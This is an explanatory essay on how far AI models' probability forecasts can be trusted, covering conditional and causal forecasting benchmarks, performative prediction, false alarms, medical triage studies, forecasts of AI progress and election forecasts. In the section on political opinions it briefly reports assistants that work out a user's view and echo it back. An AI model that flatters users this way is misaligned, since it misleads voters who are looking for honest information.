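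### Testing AI on conditional and causal questions

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around the end of 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Alexander, who reported this in November 2026, gives no figures but writes that the models seemed not to fully understand the concept. The researchers expect gradual improvement. They believe AI is still worse than top superforecasters on these questions but would not guess how it compares with an average smart person. They are preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

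Causal forecasts are harder to test, because the man either takes the course or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A computer game avoids this problem, since researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. They changed one civilization's government to a republic, or gave it 500 extra gold, and asked models to forecast the altered game. Telling the models about the change improved the forecasts of all nine models on average, but the researchers present this part as a demonstration.

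A larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers paused eight Freeciv games and continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. They asked 24 models for the probability of an outcome, revealed one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. The correct second answer was how often the outcome occurred in the continuations where that fact was true. This tests conditional forecasts, because the researchers revealed facts without changing the game.

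When the fact clearly mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. Their mean squared distance from the correct probability was 0.119, a typical error of about 34 percentage points. Ignoring the fact and using the base rate from other games gave a lower figure, 0.064, which no model beat.

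Most of this error probably has little to do with conditions. Someone who knew the right probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. The models' main weakness was misjudging the games even before the fact came out. They also ran at the lowest reasoning settings available and received a written report instead of the full state of the game.

The same study tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic. Given how contagious the disease was and how many of 5,000 people had caught it by day 20, the models forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, with an average error score of about 0.7 compared with 2.86. More capable models tended to do better.

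This result is encouraging, but the task didn't test whether models would mistake a correlation for an effect, as someone could in the bookkeeping course example. The researchers decided who got the vaccine and told the models how well it worked, so the models only had to calculate an effect.

### Causal forecasts for sale

Alexander lists FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic as companies that already offer conditional forecasts. FutureSearch also sells causal forecasts, which it calls "decision forecasts". The user enters a question and at least two options, such as giving an organization nothing, $300,000 or $2 million. According to FutureSearch's *Decision*, the system researches all the options together and gives a probability, quantity or date for each.

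The method is mostly a prompt with instructions for the forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who will decide soon, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecast should include other people's reactions to the decision. For example, a public donation might attract further donors, while an anonymous one would not. Users can replace these assumptions with their own.

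FutureSearch expects this to work when one particular person is making a close, hard-to-reverse decision and supplies the background. Legislation does not meet these conditions because no single person decides it, and the company says it has not fixed the AI pause example. Based on the system's explanations, the company judges the forecasts to be as good as a great human adviser's, but it reports no test of their accuracy. The researchers Alexander spoke to were unenthusiastic about simply telling an AI to answer the causal question.

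A user of an ordinary assistant can still use this idea. The unemployed man could write that he will decide this week and wants to know what each option would cause, not what his choice would suggest about him. He should also ask which differences between people who enroll and people who don't could explain their results. The answer might prompt him to mention his two years out of work.

### "An 85% chance you get divorced"

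Personal choices often meet FutureSearch's conditions, except that the user can rarely supply all the background. In an extreme case Alexander imagined on Astral Codex Ten, a user asks whether to marry someone, and the assistant reads the couple's texts and emails and answers that there is an "85% chance you get divorced within five years". Alexander considers this the most useful and least offensive way for an AI to have opinions about someone's life.

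In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that FiveThirtyNine, an early forecasting bot built on GPT-4o at the Center for AI Safety, matched the Metaculus crowd on 177 past events. But they also wrote that it was "not designed to be used in personal contexts". It relied on news and opinion articles, which don't cover ordinary couples. It would also give a probability even if the question made no sense.

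The first thing to ask about the 85% is which other couples the assistant started from. Suppose that 15% of marriages in the user's country and age group end within five years. To get from 15% to 85%, the odds have to rise by a factor of

(85/15) ÷ (15/85) ≈ 32

The messages would have to be 32 times as likely from a couple who will divorce as from one who won't. Repeated threats might be that strong a sign, but arguments about money are not, since many lasting couples have them. The same messages would imply a 63% chance of divorce if the starting group had a base rate of 5%, and 91% if it had a base rate of 25%. If the assistant starts from the divorce rate among couples who argue a lot and then raises the odds because these two argue, it counts the same evidence twice.

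The assistant also lacks facts that the couple know. People who live together say most of the important things aloud, so their messages may contain little besides shopping lists and complaints. The partner may have plans or doubts that are not recorded anywhere.

The assistant usually learns about a situation from one person, perhaps on a bad day. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) measured how far a single sentence can move an estimate by adding one favorable or unfavorable detail to descriptions of situations. For a person starting a company, the detail might be ten years of industry experience or no start-up experience. The favorable sentences raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and the unfavorable ones lowered them by 7 to 10.

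An estimate may reasonably change when a user describes their own experience, because that experience is evidence. But the user chooses which details to include, and someone who describes the three worst evenings of a relationship can change the estimate a lot without writing anything false. One remedy is to write a second account from the partner's point of view and ask again in a new conversation.

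The wording of the question can also affect the answer. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure in 60 situations. The two should add up to 100%. The average total was between 104% and 117% for 14 of the models, 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama call the excess optimism, but a model that overstates whichever outcome the question names would produce the same result. Either way, most of these models would probably give a marriage better odds when asked whether it will last than when asked whether it will end. A user can ask both questions and see how far the total is from 100%.

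As with other five-year forecasts, we have no record showing whether such estimates are accurate. If the user calls off the wedding because of the 85% estimate, no one can ever check it against an outcome. The couples who marry anyway may have good reasons that the assistant didn't know about. If so, they would divorce less often than forecast, and the assistant would look too pessimistic even if its estimates were right across all the couples who asked.

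### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast in a private chat has no effect on the central bank, but a divorce forecast can affect the outcome because it reaches at least one of the two people whose behavior will decide it. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues called cases where a prediction influences what it predicts "performative prediction". Published election forecasts may also have this effect.

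Let g(p) be the probability of divorce once the couple have heard the forecast p. The forecast is correct if

g(p) = p

Here are two imaginary couples who react in opposite ways:

| Forecast the couple hear | Actual risk if bad news discourages them | Actual risk if bad news makes them seek help |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 85% | 30% |
| Less than 50% | 20% | 60% |

If hearing a high chance of divorce would make a couple lose heart, forecasts of 85% and 20% could each prove correct, because the couple's chance of divorce depends on which one the assistant gives them. An assistant would be perfectly calibrated whether it told every such couple 85% or 20%, but telling them 85% would cause far more divorces. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that personal forecasts are harmless.

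For the couple who seek help, no forecast is correct. If they hear 60%, they go to counseling and the risk drops to 30%. If they hear 30%, they relax and it rises to 60%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) treats the forecast as one of the causes of the outcome and also finds cases with no correct forecast. At least one correct forecast always exists if the risk changes smoothly with the forecast, but this couple's risk jumps when the forecast crosses 50%.

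The paper's solution is to forecast the outcome for each possible response. "60% if you carry on as you are, 30% if you go to counseling" stays correct whatever the couple decide, as long as the forecast affects their marriage only through that decision. The couple can check only the estimate for the option they choose.

A forecast can also become wrong if many users act on it. If all 200 job seekers took the bookkeeping course because of the assistant's 62% estimate, 100 of them would find jobs, and the success rate among those who took it would fall to 50%.

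### Acting as if the AI already knew

Some people change their behavior merely because they believe an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) showed this in four experiments with 1,305 people, using a version of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox.

In the main version, box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The contents were already fixed, as participants knew, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking box B alone.

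In the puzzle, conditional and causal forecasts support different choices. If the AI is accurate, people who take only box B usually find $3 in it, which is a reason to take only that box. But the choice can't change what's in the box, so there is also a reason to take both. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is rational, and Naito and Shirado don't call either choice irrational.

In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only box B when an AI had supposedly made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random device. The AI had not actually predicted anything, and the researchers had said nothing about its accuracy, but participants guessed on average that it would be right about 62% of the time. If the AI is right with probability a, people who take only box B get 3a dollars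 on average, and people who take both get 1 + 3(1 − a). Taking only box B pays more on average only if a is above two thirds, so at the average guess even the conditional forecast favored taking both.

The third experiment used everyday stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether the participant will interview elsewhere. Turning down another interview can no longer affect the offer. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra opportunity in 11% of cases when nobody had made a prediction and 27% when an AI had. The effect is not specific to AI, since the figure was 37% when a human expert had made the prediction.

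In the last experiment, people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and a growing share of that half did. The AI's accuracy over both groups rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people who kept finding box B empty also had an ordinary reason to start taking both. In the fifth round, 31% of that group still took only box B.

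No participant saw a prediction before choosing, and none received a probability, so the experiments don't show how someone would react to an 85% chance of divorce. They suggest, though, that some people treat a prediction about themselves as a fact to adapt to, even though the choice is still theirs.

### What the user has to supply

Even a perfect causal forecast doesn't settle a choice, because the user still has to say what the outcomes are worth. Let V be the value of finding a job, C the price of the course, and p₁ and p₀ the chances of a job with and without it. Taking the course is better on average if

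p₁ − p₀ > C/V

Here the decision threshold applies to the difference that the choice makes. If the man values a job at 10,000 euros, the course is worth taking only if it raises his chances by more than 12 points. For someone who values a job at 20,000 euros, the threshold is 6 points. If both received the same accurate forecast of an 8-point gain, only the second should enroll.

Choosing which outcome to forecast is also a matter of values. Someone deciding whether to marry who looked only at the chance of divorce would always stay single, because people who never marry can't divorce. To compare the options, the user needs an outcome that is possible either way, such as being happy with this partner in five years or having children. One person may think five good years are worth a divorce, while another would do almost anything to avoid one. If an assistant replies "Don't marry", its answer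 depends on a judgment about how to weigh these outcomes, which the user hasn't made and may not share.

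## Can an assistant's probabilities warn people of risks?

The users in the examples so far asked for a probability, but people can't ask about a risk they have never heard of. An assistant that only answers questions won't warn them about it. In 2024, Phan and colleagues hoped that forecasting built into chatbots would help people anticipate severe risks, including some that experts can foresee but the public can't yet. They also warned that forecasting can lead people to neglect tail risks, the unlikely events that do the most damage.

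### When a 2% chance is worth mentioning

Suppose the mortgage buyer asks the assistant to summarize the seller's documents, which describe an extension but include no building permit for it. The assistant estimates a 2% chance that the city will make the next owner tear the extension down, which would cost 20,000 euros. A lawyer would charge 300 euros to check this before she signs. Ignoring the risk would cost her 400 euros on average, 100 more than the lawyer. The assistant should mention the risk, even though she asked only for a summary and the city probably won't make her tear the extension down.

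By the cost-loss rule, a 2% risk is worth protecting against if the loss would be more than 50 times the cost of protection (1/0.02 = 50). At 0.1%, the loss has to be more than 1,000 times the cost. An assistant that leaves out every risk it considers "unlikely" will therefore leave out some that are worth protecting against.

The buyer hasn't said what she stands to lose, so the assistant has to guess. It also has to consider that a warning will take up her time and worry her. There is little point in warning her about a risk she obviously knows about, such as a rise in interest rates.

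### False alarms

Most warnings about rare conditions go to people who don't have them, even if the warning system is good. Suppose a serious condition affects 1 in 1,000 users of a health assistant, and a warning reaches 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 100,000 users:

| | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 90 | 4,995 |
| Not warned | 10 | 94,905 |

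Only 90 of the 5,085 people warned (1.8%) have the condition. The percentage is low because the odds of having it started at 1 to 999. The warning is still informative, because it multiplies those odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%).

At a probability of 1.8%, getting checked is worthwhile for these people if missing the condition would be more than about 57 times as bad as the check itself. A blood test for a deadly disease easily meets that standard, but a risky operation to look for a mild one doesn't. Users can make this comparison if the assistant tells them "about 2 in 100 people with your answers have this", but not if it only says "You may have a serious condition".

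Reducing false alarms would improve the warning more than catching the last few cases. If the warning reached all 100 people with the condition, the share of warned people who have it would rise only to 2.0%. If the warning reached 1% of healthy people instead of 5%, the share would rise to 8.3%.

False alarms also add up for anyone who asks often. A healthy person who asks about 20 unrelated symptoms, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of getting at least one. After a few false alarms, the person may stop reading the warnings.

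### Why small probabilities are hard to check

If an assistant says 1% and the true rate is 2%, some users will make the wrong choice, but it takes a very long record to discover the error. Suppose we want a test that wrongly rejects an accurate forecast only 5% of the time and detects a true rate of q instead of the stated p 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of settled cases is:

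n = [1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In each row of this table, the true rate is twice the stated one:

| Stated probability | True rate | Settled cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | about 15 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 80,000 |

Someone who learned the outcome of one 1% forecast a week would need about 15 years to collect 800 outcomes. Using the Brier score doesn't remove the need for so many outcomes, because saying 1% when the true rate is 2% worsens the expected score by only 0.0001. A developer could therefore measure an excellent average score for an assistant that is wrong by a factor of two about every rare risk.

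Developers have enough users to collect 800 cases quickly, but they would have to find out what happened to those users. The cases would also have to be of the same kind, since accuracy on building permits is not evidence of accuracy on blood clots. For a familiar risk, checking the base rate behind the estimate is easier. Health agencies and insurers have often counted far more than 800 cases, and a user can ask the assistant where the base rate came from.

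### Capped forecasts

Many builders of forecasting bots cap the bots' forecasts to keep them between 1% and 99%. Among the winning bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament, those with a cap tended to score higher than those without one (a correlation of 0.48).

This happens because the tournament uses a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a bot gives an event a probability of 0.01%. Raising that to a floor of 1% lowers the bot's score by about one point if the event doesn't happen, but raises it by about 460 points if it does. The floor therefore raises the average score if more than about 1 in 460 of the events that the bot puts at 0.01% happen. Forecasters can easily be wrong that often by misreading a question or relying on an old article.

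An assistant that never gives a probability below 1% can mislead someone who has to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose insurance against a loss of 20,000 euros costs 20 euros, so it is worth buying only if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. The expected loss is 200 euros at 1 in 100, which justifies the insurance, but only 2 euros at 1 in 10,000, which does not. The assistant would say 1% in both cases, and recalibrating its estimates later could not separate them.

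Removing the cap wouldn't make the smaller number trustworthy. If the assistant misunderstands 1 question in 200, its "1 in 10,000" can't be taken literally, however well it reasons about the others. Recalibration can also distort small probabilities. The formula that improved the average score of Bridgewater's scaffold would turn 1% into about 0.035% (1 in 2,900), but nobody has shown that it is accurate for probabilities that small. An assistant could instead say "below 1%, and I can't tell how far below", and give the official rate if there is one.

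### Health

Doctors have long used probabilities this way, estimating how likely a disease is before a test and revising the estimate afterwards. Suppose a test, like the warning above, detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, but the patient's symptoms already put the probability of disease at 10%. A positive result raises it to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 1.2%. The same evidence gave a random user a probability of only 1.8%, but for this patient it is strong grounds for treatment, so an assistant should ask about symptoms before it raises an alarm.

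*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' estimates with an AI's and reported that doctors often estimate the probability of a diagnosis poorly, both before and after testing. Models have changed a lot since then, and newer evaluations mostly test triage, or judging how urgently someone needs care.

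The most worrying result comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers presented each to the tool under 16 conditions. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognized classic ones such as stroke. But it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. They needed an emergency department, and waiting a day could be fatal. Xu and colleagues point out that the size of the forecasting error alone doesn't measure the harm from a delayed warning.

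In borderline cases, the tool's advice also often changed, usually toward less urgent care, when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The odds of a change were 11.7 times higher with such a comment. If 5% of recommendations would have changed anyway, 38% would change with the comment, though the study's margin of error allows anything from 16% to 66%. People describing symptoms to an assistant would do well to leave out other people's opinions of how serious the symptoms are.

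In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, the models mostly made the opposite error, recommending care that people didn't need. Researchers gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 cases, ten times each. All the models except GPT-5 recognized the emergencies every time, and GPT-5 did so in 17 or 18 of 20 attempts, depending on the version. Even the model that did best on cases needing no doctor recognized only 48% of them and recommended care for the rest.

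The two studies are compatible, because the first was designed to find failures and the second included only two emergencies. An assistant can recognize textbook emergencies, miss unusual ones and also send too many healthy people to a doctor.

Two evaluations from fall 2026 count errors in both directions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* covers depression in older people.

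| Subject | Assistant | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing problems | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing problems | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Late-life depression | ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Late-life depression | Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Late-life depression | Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

On high-risk breathing problems, the rates of too little urgency were higher: 8%, 16% and 22% for the three assistants.

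These percentages depend on how many high-risk cases the researchers included. A third of the responses about breathing problems concerned high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5's results roughly correspond to warning 90% of people at high risk and 8% of the rest. At those rates, about 85% of its warnings in the test would be right. If only 1 in 100 real users were at high risk, about 10% of its warnings would be right.

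All four evaluations score the assistant's advice, not a probability, and advice depends on both how likely a serious illness is and how bad it would be to wait. An assistant that tells a patient with ketoacidosis to wait a day may have underestimated the probability or accepted too much risk. These errors need different remedies, and researchers could tell them apart by also asking for the probability. Users can also ask, "What is the most dangerous thing this could be, how likely is it, and how quickly would I need treatment?" If the answer is 3% and "within hours", most people would go to the hospital.

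### Events without precedent

Health estimates can start from past patients, but some of the risks people most want to be warned about, including those from AI itself, have no past cases. The best-known recent test of forecasts made without past cases comes from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, and by the start of 2026 only one had been solved. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the remaining six that year.

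In September, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem by proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents needed about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Two organizations that support the proof checker Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

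In an earlier interview, Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland noted that the seven problems were about 100 years old on average and that people had solved one. That is one solution in 700 problem-years, or less than 1% a year for the remaining six together. But this base rate describes human mathematicians. Mayland gave more weight to an early 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution might be a year and a half away, and estimated a 40% chance by 2030. The median estimate for both experts and superforecasters was about 20%.

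Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. No solution from the fall of 2026 can qualify before the fall of 2028, so the 2% will probably count as a good forecast. Yet it would have badly misled anyone who took it as the chance that AI would soon be able to solve such a problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also has strict criteria, which require an AI to work independently, but Alpöge guided Claude's search.

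### Does forecasting fail on AI progress?

Alexander writes that forecasting techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail for AI, where top forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress every year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists many examples. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

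Some experts told Alexander they see no problem. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and a list of surprises leaves out the low forecasts for events that didn't happen. For example, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus users how likely this was to happen by the end of June 2025. The 73 forecasters gave a median of 1%, and no AI system solved one.

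One surprise is weak evidence that forecasters are too slow. If the events they rate at 5% really happen 20% of the time, the first solution was only four times as likely as it would have been if they were calibrated. The second solution adds little evidence, because the same leap in mathematical ability probably produced both.

A fairer test uses questions chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, about long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. But forecasts that the same people make at the same time can share a wrong assumption, so several misses about AI may come from one mistake.

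Other forecasts were about right or predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly on target. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a similar result for 2025 benchmarks, though the forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman, predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

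Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The length extrapolated from tests is 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found in its own internal work. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still overestimate how fast AI's performance in an office will improve.

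This record is a reason to adjust forecasts of AI progress rather than ignore them. Year-ahead forecasts about familiar tests have been reasonably accurate, but those about mathematics have been far too low. Todd attributes the mistakes partly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He also overlooked that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for this.

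Even forecasters who know about the trend can underestimate AI progress. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra expected that by the end of the year AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, though the measurement is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too low. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) writes that extending trend lines has worked for AI's abilities but not for politics and the economy, which increasingly determine how AI affects people.

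An assistant asked about AI progress will probably draw on the same base rates and articles as these forecasters, so a user should ask which trend the estimate is based on and what the probability would be if that trend sped up.

A forecast that is too low can still be a useful warning. Suppose a mathematician in the summer of 2026 was about to spend three years on the Navier–Stokes problem, and all that work would be wasted if AI solved it first. If the chance of that was 5%, the expected loss was about eight weeks of work, which was enough to justify spending a few weeks preparing another project. A 50% chance would have raised the expected loss to 18 months, and the mathematician should probably have switched projects immediately.

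## Would probability estimates from assistants improve public debate?

Forecasts could also reach people who never asked for them. When Phan and colleagues released the forecasting bot FiveThirtyNine in 2024, they proposed putting AI forecasts in chatbots, beside social media posts and in news stories. Someone reading an article about a California AI safety bill, for example, would see an estimate of the bill's chance of becoming law. They hoped for benefits like those of Wikipedia and of Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts.

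They start from online disputes in which each side states the most extreme version of its view. They hoped that a forecasting AI, which answers within seconds at very little cost, could act as a "neutral intelligent third party". Suppose one person posts that a new tax will certainly cause a recession, and another replies that it will make no difference at all. If an assistant estimates that the tax raises the chance of a recession from 15% to 20%, both would have to explain why their claims differ from the estimate.

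This works only if the forecast is accurate, both sides accept it, and it answers the question they are arguing about. The forecast in the news example doesn't meet the last condition, because it gives the chance that the governor signs the bill, while supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill would make AI safer. Answering that question requires a causal forecast, which is much harder to check. Phan and colleagues also did not report testing whether seeing a probability makes anyone more moderate.

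### The claim of superhuman forecasting

FiveThirtyNine wrote search queries, summarized the articles it found, and weighed the reasons for and against the event. It then corrected for the news media's preference for negative and sensational stories and checked its estimate once more before answering. It gave Donald Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

Phan and colleagues tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, which they believed was the training cutoff for its model, GPT-4o. The bot was 87.7% accurate and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate, a difference of about one question. They called the bot superhuman because crowds usually forecast better than individuals.

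Critics objected within days. FutureSearch, which disclosed that it was building a competing product, collected the main problems in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. The bot's search filter relied on publication dates, but publishers update old articles, so later news could leak through. One article on Israel and Iran dated 2022 contained news from April 2024. The result also failed to replicate. When the researcher Danny Halawi ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023, its Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141.

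FutureSearch added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, and asked whether it would still have won if they had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues later warned in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a good score on past questions may not carry over to real forecasting.

Phan and colleagues had listed many limits themselves. The bot did poorly on very recent events, and it assumed that Joe Biden was still running for president unless it found an article saying otherwise. Its forecasts could also contradict one another. One early user got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, but a 30% chance that it would have one before 2040. Phan and colleagues also warned of self-fulfilling forecasts and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without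 checking it.

The objection about accuracy is weaker now, because live tests in 2026 no longer found a clear difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and top human forecasters. News outlets have also begun to adopt probabilities, though not from AI. In late 2025, CNN and CNBC agreed to show those implied by betting prices on the prediction market Kalshi.

### Forecasts instead of political opinions

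Voters already ask chatbots political questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes people who used AI to research their ballots for the US midterm elections, and even to choose a candidate. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

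In the July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that assistants aren't supposed to have political opinions, so at best they decline to say which candidate is better and at worst they work out the user's opinion and repeat it. Alexander would instead have the assistant describe what the world might look like under each candidate, then discuss with the user which world is better. If it expected a recession under one and a boom under the other, that might settle the user's choice without the assistant endorsing anyone.

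He places forecasts between fact and opinion, because people can choose a forecasting method by how well it predicts, whatever its political implications. But only one candidate takes office, so nobody can check the forecast for the losing candidate. An assistant also favors some voters' concerns if it forecasts economic growth and leaves out immigration or abortion. Users can correct this by naming the outcomes they care about.

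Even forecasts of who will win, a simpler question, are hard to check. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to show whether a forecaster is any good. By the formula used for rare risks in the previous section, reliably detecting that candidates given an 80% chance win only 70% of the time would take about 109 elections, or 436 years. A forecaster can build a record faster on other questions, but users then have to assume that its skill carries over to elections.

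Alexander doubts that people will listen to assistants. He sees intelligent people on social media, including some who build or invest in AI, repeat claims that an assistant could refute in a moment. Governments also adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, and adding an assistant to the experts may not change that. He hopes a series of good calls will build trust over many years. He also thinks people who dismiss "11%" as false precision from a human forecaster will accept it from a machine.

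His own reaction to an unwelcome forecast supports the doubt. Two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his movement has put much of its money into. He decided that such systems probably aren't good at this kind of question. That may be true, but anyone can say the same about a forecast they dislike. He also didn't need to reject the number, because a 1% chance can justify a campaign if the treaty is valuable enough and the campaign makes it more likely.

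### How people read an election forecast

Election forecasts are the probabilities that the public has argued about most. Forecasters usually start from an expected share of the vote and convert it into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50) / s)

Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate who is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a typical forecast error of 2 percentage points. The expected vote is one typical error above 50%, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning, although pollsters would traditionally call such a race a statistical tie.

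Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed forecasts of an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 Americans. Some saw the candidate's expected vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. A share of 55% and an 87% chance of winning expressed the same forecast, but people read them very differently:

| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
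|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide. Of the people who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one percentage point of that number, so they had probably confused the two. Of those who saw both figures, 2.1% did so.

The researchers then had 1,171 people play a voting game. In each round, players could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they won or lost $2 depending on the result. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when a team's chance of winning was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The expected vote share had no detectable effect on voting. If real voters behave this way, publishing an election forecast can change the result.

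The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in the experiment were underconfident. Gelman couldn't find evidence for this in the paper, but the table has some, since people estimated an 87% chance of winning as 70%. Both sides were partly right, because people underestimated the chance of winning but also overestimated the margin.

The effect on turnout is less certain. Urminsky and Shen also found that people shown a probability overestimated the margin, but across four of their studies, with 854 people, found no significant effect on the intention to vote. Westwood and colleagues' own survey couldn't have shown much of an effect, because 93% of participants said they would vote. Gelman says he doesn't know whether such forecasts can swing an election.

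An assistant that gives a candidate's chance of winning should also give the expected vote share, because either number alone misleads many readers. People who see only the vote share, for example, underestimate how likely the leader is to win. Readers can also ask an assistant whether an 87% chance of winning means 87% of the votes, which they can't do with a television graphic.

### When millions of people ask the same few models

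Averaging many people's estimates works well when their errors differ, because estimates that are too high cancel those that are too low. If everyone consults the same assistant, the errors stop cancelling. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate.

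Suppose n people estimate a probability, each with a typical error of e, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. If their errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the typical error of their average is

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here are the results for 1,000 people, with and without an assistant that makes each of them more accurate:

| | Typical error of one person | Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average |
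|---|---|---|---|
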